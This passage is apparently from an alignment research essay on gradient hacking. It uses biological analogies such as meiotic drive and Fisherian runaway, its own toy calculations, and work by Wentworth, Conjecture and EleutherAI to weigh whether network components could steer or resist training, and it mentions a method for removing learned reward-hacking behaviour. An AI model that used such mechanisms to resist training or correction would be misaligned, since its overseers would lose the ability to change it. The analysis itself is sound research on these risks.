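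Early attempts to demonstrate the effect failed. In Hubinger's first example, the model would perform very poorly if training changed its objective. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) argues that this cannot stop gradient descent and notes that Hubinger no longer endorses the example. A commenter on Hubinger's essay had trained a digit classifier to make one specific mistake that was meant to survive further training. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected it, though the commenter had not tried very hard. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a longer group effort that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

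### Demons in imperfect search

*Demons in Imperfect Search* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a more general pattern that requires no intelligence. Gradient descent uses only local information, like a ball rolling downhill, so barriers in the landscape can steer it. If some barriers steer the ball towards places where they are taller, a feedback loop can develop, and the ball ends up among the barriers best at containing it. Wentworth calls these barriers demons. One of his examples is the origin of life, in which some chemicals happened to alter reaction barriers in ways that produced more of the same chemicals.

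A commenter asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum. Wentworth answered that the difference is the competition between barriers, which selects for effective steering. He did not know which properties of a landscape would make this happen.

A fixed loss function can contain such a feedback loop (own calculation). Let

L = −x + a sin(x − y), where a = εy

and ε is small. The first term is a steady slope in the x direction. The second adds diagonal ridges whose height a increases with y. While the ridges are low, gradient flow crosses them, but it spends slightly longer on the stretches that push it towards larger y. Averaged over many ridges, their height therefore grows at

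da/dt ≈ εa²

This is the rich-get-richer equation again. Once *a* reaches about one half, gradient flow can no longer cross the ridges and follows a single valley, which halves its speed in the *x* direction. A valley at 80 degrees to the slope would cut that speed to 3 per cent of its original value.

A demon of this kind can slow training or send it to a poor solution, but it cannot let a worse component that starts rare take over, because the loss is fixed. If several sets of ridges compete, the one that starts higher has a head start. The feedback in this example comes from the choice of function, and the example does not show how often real losses have this shape.

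### When gradient descent and natural selection are equivalent

How far biological analogies apply depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) studies a single network, rather than a population, that undergoes random mutations, each accepted with a probability that depends on the change in loss. For very small mutations, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with Gaussian noise.

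A short calculation explains the connection. Suppose a parent has parameters w and fitness f(w), and a mutant has parameters w + m. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, with variance σ² in each coordinate. For small m, the mutant's fitness differs from the parent's by about m·∇f. If the mutant replaces the parent with probability ½ + c m·∇f, the average change is

E[m(½ + c m·∇f)] = cσ²∇f

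On average, then, selection moves the parameters up the fitness gradient, but individual steps are much noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ in each coordinate.

The equivalence depends on these conditions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuous values.
- Mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction.
- Each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises.
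- Lineages do not exchange genes.

Thorough recombination can replace the last two. If it mixes genes so well that each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own average effect, many mutations can spread at once and the population still moves along the gradient. If mutations are biased towards some directions, the average step is too.

The first condition excludes frequency-dependent fitness. Both versions also leave out conflict within the genome, where a gene gains by harming the organism, and the version without recombination omits most of what happens in sexual populations. The equivalence is a good reason to think of gradient descent as selection on a fixed criterion, but it doesn't support the analogy with selfish genes, because its assumptions rule out such genes.

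It also compares a whole network to an organism, but the question here is about parts of one network. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) offers a closer comparison. Random initial weights provide a large pool of patterns, and gradient descent amplifies those that reduce error and weakens others. The paper adds that training cannot generate new variation in one place without disturbing the rest of the network. A selfish component would therefore have to be present in the initial pool or be built by gradient descent, which builds only what lowers the loss locally.

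### Meiotic drive

In most animals and plants, a parent with two versions of a gene passes each to half of its offspring. Meiotic drive is a bias in this process. For example, the t haplotype in mice is a group of linked genes that damages sperm lacking it, so a male with one copy passes it to more than half of his offspring.

Let k be the fraction of offspring that receive the driving version from a parent with one copy. Suppose that one copy does no harm, but animals with two copies survive less often by a fraction s. If p is the driver's share of all copies of the gene, and mating is random, its advantage over the normal version is

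(2k − 1) − sp

before dividing by average fitness (own calculation). With k = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the advantage falls from 0.8 when the driver is rare to 0.3 when it is nearly universal. The driver therefore spreads from any starting share until it fixes, and average survival falls to half its original value. If two copies were always fatal, the driver would stop at a share of 80 per cent and only 36 per cent of offspring would survive.

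This is a full takeover from rarity by a worse type, and it happens because the gene's transmission does not depend only on its contribution to the organism. Frequency dependence is not the cause, since with s = 0 the advantage would be 0.8 at every share. The frequency dependence comes from the harm to animals with two copies, and it works against the driver.

Frequency dependence also limits another of Wentworth's examples, a gene that causes parents to have more sons. A commenter objected that as males become common, each male has fewer offspring on average, which should stop the gene from spreading. The objection fails if the gene is on the Y chromosome, which only sons inherit.

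Plain gradient descent has no equivalent of this bias. It updates each parameter in proportion to that parameter's effect on the loss, so a component that contributes badly cannot be transmitted well. With two components, the extra factor in softmax training changes only the speed of training. Designers can deliberately separate transmission from contribution, as they do with load-balancing biases.

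*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses such a separation for safety. It adds two sets of trainable weights to a model and steers what the model learns from detected cheating into one of them, which developers remove before deployment. The separation is imperfect, because undetected cheating can still update the remaining weights and useful skills can end up in the discarded ones. But if the removable weights already make undetected cheating likely, further examples of it cause smaller updates to the remaining weights.

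A bias can also arise accidentally from how training weights its data. Suppose a model repeatedly learns from its own accepted answers, and the loss averages over the tokens in each answer (own calculation). The model chooses between two strategies with its first token. Strategy A produces 200-token answers, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of them. Strategy B produces 100-token answers, and the checker accepts 60 per cent. The first token of a B answer gets twice the weight because the loss averages over half as many tokens, so B's overall weight relative to A's is (0.6/100)/(0.9/200) = 4/3. If the model's choice of strategy matches these weights after each round of training, B grows from 1 per cent to half of all answers in 16 rounds and then approaches 100 per cent.

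B scores worse on the checker but takes over even when it starts out rare, much like a driving gene. Its advantage is the same however common it is. Giving each answer's first token equal weight would remove that advantage.

Recombination normally limits selfish genes because it can separate them from the genes they work with from one generation to the next. In the t haplotype, an inverted stretch of chromosome keeps the harmful genes together with those that protect against them. By default, nothing separates the parts of a network during training. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, is a loose counterpart to recombination, since no neuron can depend on another particular neuron being active.

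### Fisherian runaway

A peacock with a large tail is easier for predators to catch, but peahens prefer males with large tails. In Fisherian runaway, named after the geneticist Ronald Fisher, a trait and a preference for it strengthen each other. Kidd (2022) explains in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* that the preference may begin because a large tail at first indicates a healthy male, or it may arise by chance. Females who choose large-tailed males then have sons whom other females also prefer.

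In a simple model of this process (own calculation), a fraction y of females mate only with long-tailed males, and the rest choose at random. Long-tailed males' chance of survival is lower by a fraction s, and each son is equally likely to inherit his tail type from his mother or his father. If y stays fixed, the share of males born with long tails settles at y/s, or at one if y exceeds s.

With s = 0.2, half of all males are born with long tails when 10% of females are choosy, rising to all males when 20% are. For a fixed level of preference, the trait has negative frequency dependence, meaning it does better when it is rare, because choosy females then have fewer long-tailed males to choose from.

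The positive feedback comes from the preference. Choosy females have offspring with long-tailed males, so the genes for the preference and the tail occur together more often than by chance. As the tail spreads, the preference spreads too, which increases the mating advantage of long-tailed males. Runaway selection therefore depends on the trait and the preference increasing together, and positive frequency dependence in the tail alone would not be enough.

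The counterpart in a network would need one part that determines how strongly training reinforces another, and that grows when the other part does. A router and an expert come close, since Ahrac and colleagues showed that their weights move in the same direction for the inputs the expert receives. But gradient descent updates both to reduce the same loss, so under gradient flow they cannot keep strengthening each other once doing so would raise the loss. The peahens' choice has no such limit, because it determines which males become fathers even if the trait they prefer makes males less likely to survive.

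A model trained on its own scores of its answers would fit the analogy better. The same weights would affect both what the model writes and how it scores writing, so a tendency to write in one style and a tendency to score that style highly could grow together. Quality by an outside measure could fall meanwhile, because the model's scoring can change during training, unlike a fixed loss. To test this, researchers could compare such a model with one trained on scores from a frozen copy.

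Kidd concludes that Fisherian runaway is not gradient hacking, because no agent chooses the tail as a goal. He also notes that stochastic gradient descent has no population of mates and may be less prone to poor local optima than natural selection. But he suggests that local search could produce something similar to gradient hacking without any agent.

### The case against gradient hacking

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that selfish subnetworks would not last in ordinary supervised training. Its author had tried to construct small examples by hand and failed. Its main argument is that gradient descent updates every connected parameter at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. If one part causes errors elsewhere, training weakens that part, its inputs, its outputs and the way the rest of the network responds to it.

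Conjecture adds that idealised gradient descent follows the steepest local direction, keeps no record of earlier steps and calculates only first derivatives. Neither past usefulness nor the prospect of a lower loss later can therefore protect a component from change. A component also cannot prevent an update by making a distant part of the loss landscape worse, because the gradient contains no information about distant points.

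The argument is strong for a component's influence on outputs but weaker for its internal weights (own calculation). Let u be the strength of a component and v the strength of its connection to the output, so that it contributes uv. Suppose the loss is ½(uv)², which makes the best contribution zero. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so if u starts at 1 and v at 0.5, v falls to zero but u only falls to √0.75, or about 0.87. Training disconnects the component but leaves most of it intact, so it could regain influence if later training favoured the connection. Weight decay would gradually remove what remains of the component.

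According to Conjecture, genetic algorithms and random-mutation methods are more vulnerable than gradient descent because they accept any change that lowers the loss, including changes that combine a large benefit with a small harm. This difference applies mainly to large mutations. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* shows that, in the limit of small mutations, accepting and rejecting them amounts to noisy gradient descent, so harmful changes that accompany beneficial ones average out.

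Practical training also departs from the ideal. Conjecture lists limits on gradient size, averaging over batches, regions where the loss is nearly flat in some directions, and parts of a network that gradients do not reach. It considers most of these easy for developers to monitor, though batch averaging is probably an exception. Momentum and Adam also use earlier gradients, which the idealised argument leaves out. Each of these departures would slow or block the removal of a component whatever its share, so none requires frequency dependence.

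More recent evidence supports the same conclusion for current models. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) uses research on making models tamper-resistant to argue that current models could not easily resist supervised fine-tuning.

EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats the training objective as a fixed function of the network's parameters, with all the data built in. On this view, a network cannot literally reshape the loss landscape. Its parameters only determine its position in the landscape, and therefore which gradients it follows next. Gradient hacking under a fixed loss then comes from path dependence, and the rule against takeover from rarity still applies.

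### A claim that does need frequency dependence

*A toy model of gradient hacking* considers a mixture of a good component with share w and a bad one with the remaining share. The bad component's loss, f(w), depends on the shares. The good component contributes no loss, so the total is (1 − w)f(w), and gradient descent favours the bad component when

(1 − w)f′(w) − f(w) > 0

The bad component must therefore do worse as it becomes rarer, with its loss growing faster than 1/(1 − w). This is an extreme form of positive frequency dependence. In the boundary case, f = c/(1 − w), a component with a loss of c when alone would have a loss of 100c at a share of 1 per cent.

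If f has an upper limit M, the bad component cannot take over from a very small starting share (own calculation). The total loss at a starting share s is at most sM. The loss after a complete takeover would be c, and the loss cannot rise during training, so s must be at least c/M. The model therefore describes a head-start effect. With c = 0.1 and M = 10, the bad component needs a starting share of at least 1 per cent to take over.

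The condition also assumes that the bad component's response to its own share stays fixed. If training can change that response, it will lower f directly. One commenter doubted that the example matches gradient descent in any realistic case.

### Reinforcement learning and self-reinforcing behaviour

Conjecture limits its argument to training in which a model's outputs do not affect its future data. This excludes reinforcement learning, but the argument can extend to it when the reward function and the starting situations are fixed. Expected reward is then a fixed function of the parameters, and its exact gradient already includes the effect of early actions on later ones. The argument can still fail because training uses limited samples, so behaviour that the model never tries receives no update. It can also fail if a memory or a changing dataset carries effects from one update to the next.

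*Demons, Simulators and Gremlins* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may favour "gremlins", circuits that make some tokens more likely because those tokens will give the same circuits more influence later in the text. The post calls this a loose and basically unfounded hypothesis. A commenter asked whether a gremlin that slightly lowers expected reward could ever start to grow in a model without gremlins.

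Under exact gradients, the answer is no, as a two-token example illustrates (own calculation). Let a gremlin choose the first token with probability p. If it does, it also chooses the second. Otherwise it chooses the second with probability p. Each token it chooses earns d less than the alternative. The expected loss of reward is d(3p − p²), so increasing p changes expected reward at the rate

−d(3 − 2p)

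If the gremlin could not keep control, the rate would be −2d. With that ability, a rare gremlin's disadvantage is 3d, because each first token it controls also lowers the reward on the second. As the gremlin becomes common, the disadvantage shrinks to d. Its fitness is positively frequency-dependent but always lower than the alternative's, so the gremlin can neither invade nor persist indefinitely.

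If the gremlin's tokens received more reward than the alternative, the same ability would help it spread, but it would then be the better component. The post suggests adding or removing a feature at one point in a text, measuring how long the effect lasts, and checking whether such effects last longer after reinforcement learning. A lasting effect would not by itself identify a gremlin, because useful habits, such as continuing a program in the language it began in, also sustain themselves. The test would also need to show that removing the feature throughout the text raises expected reward.
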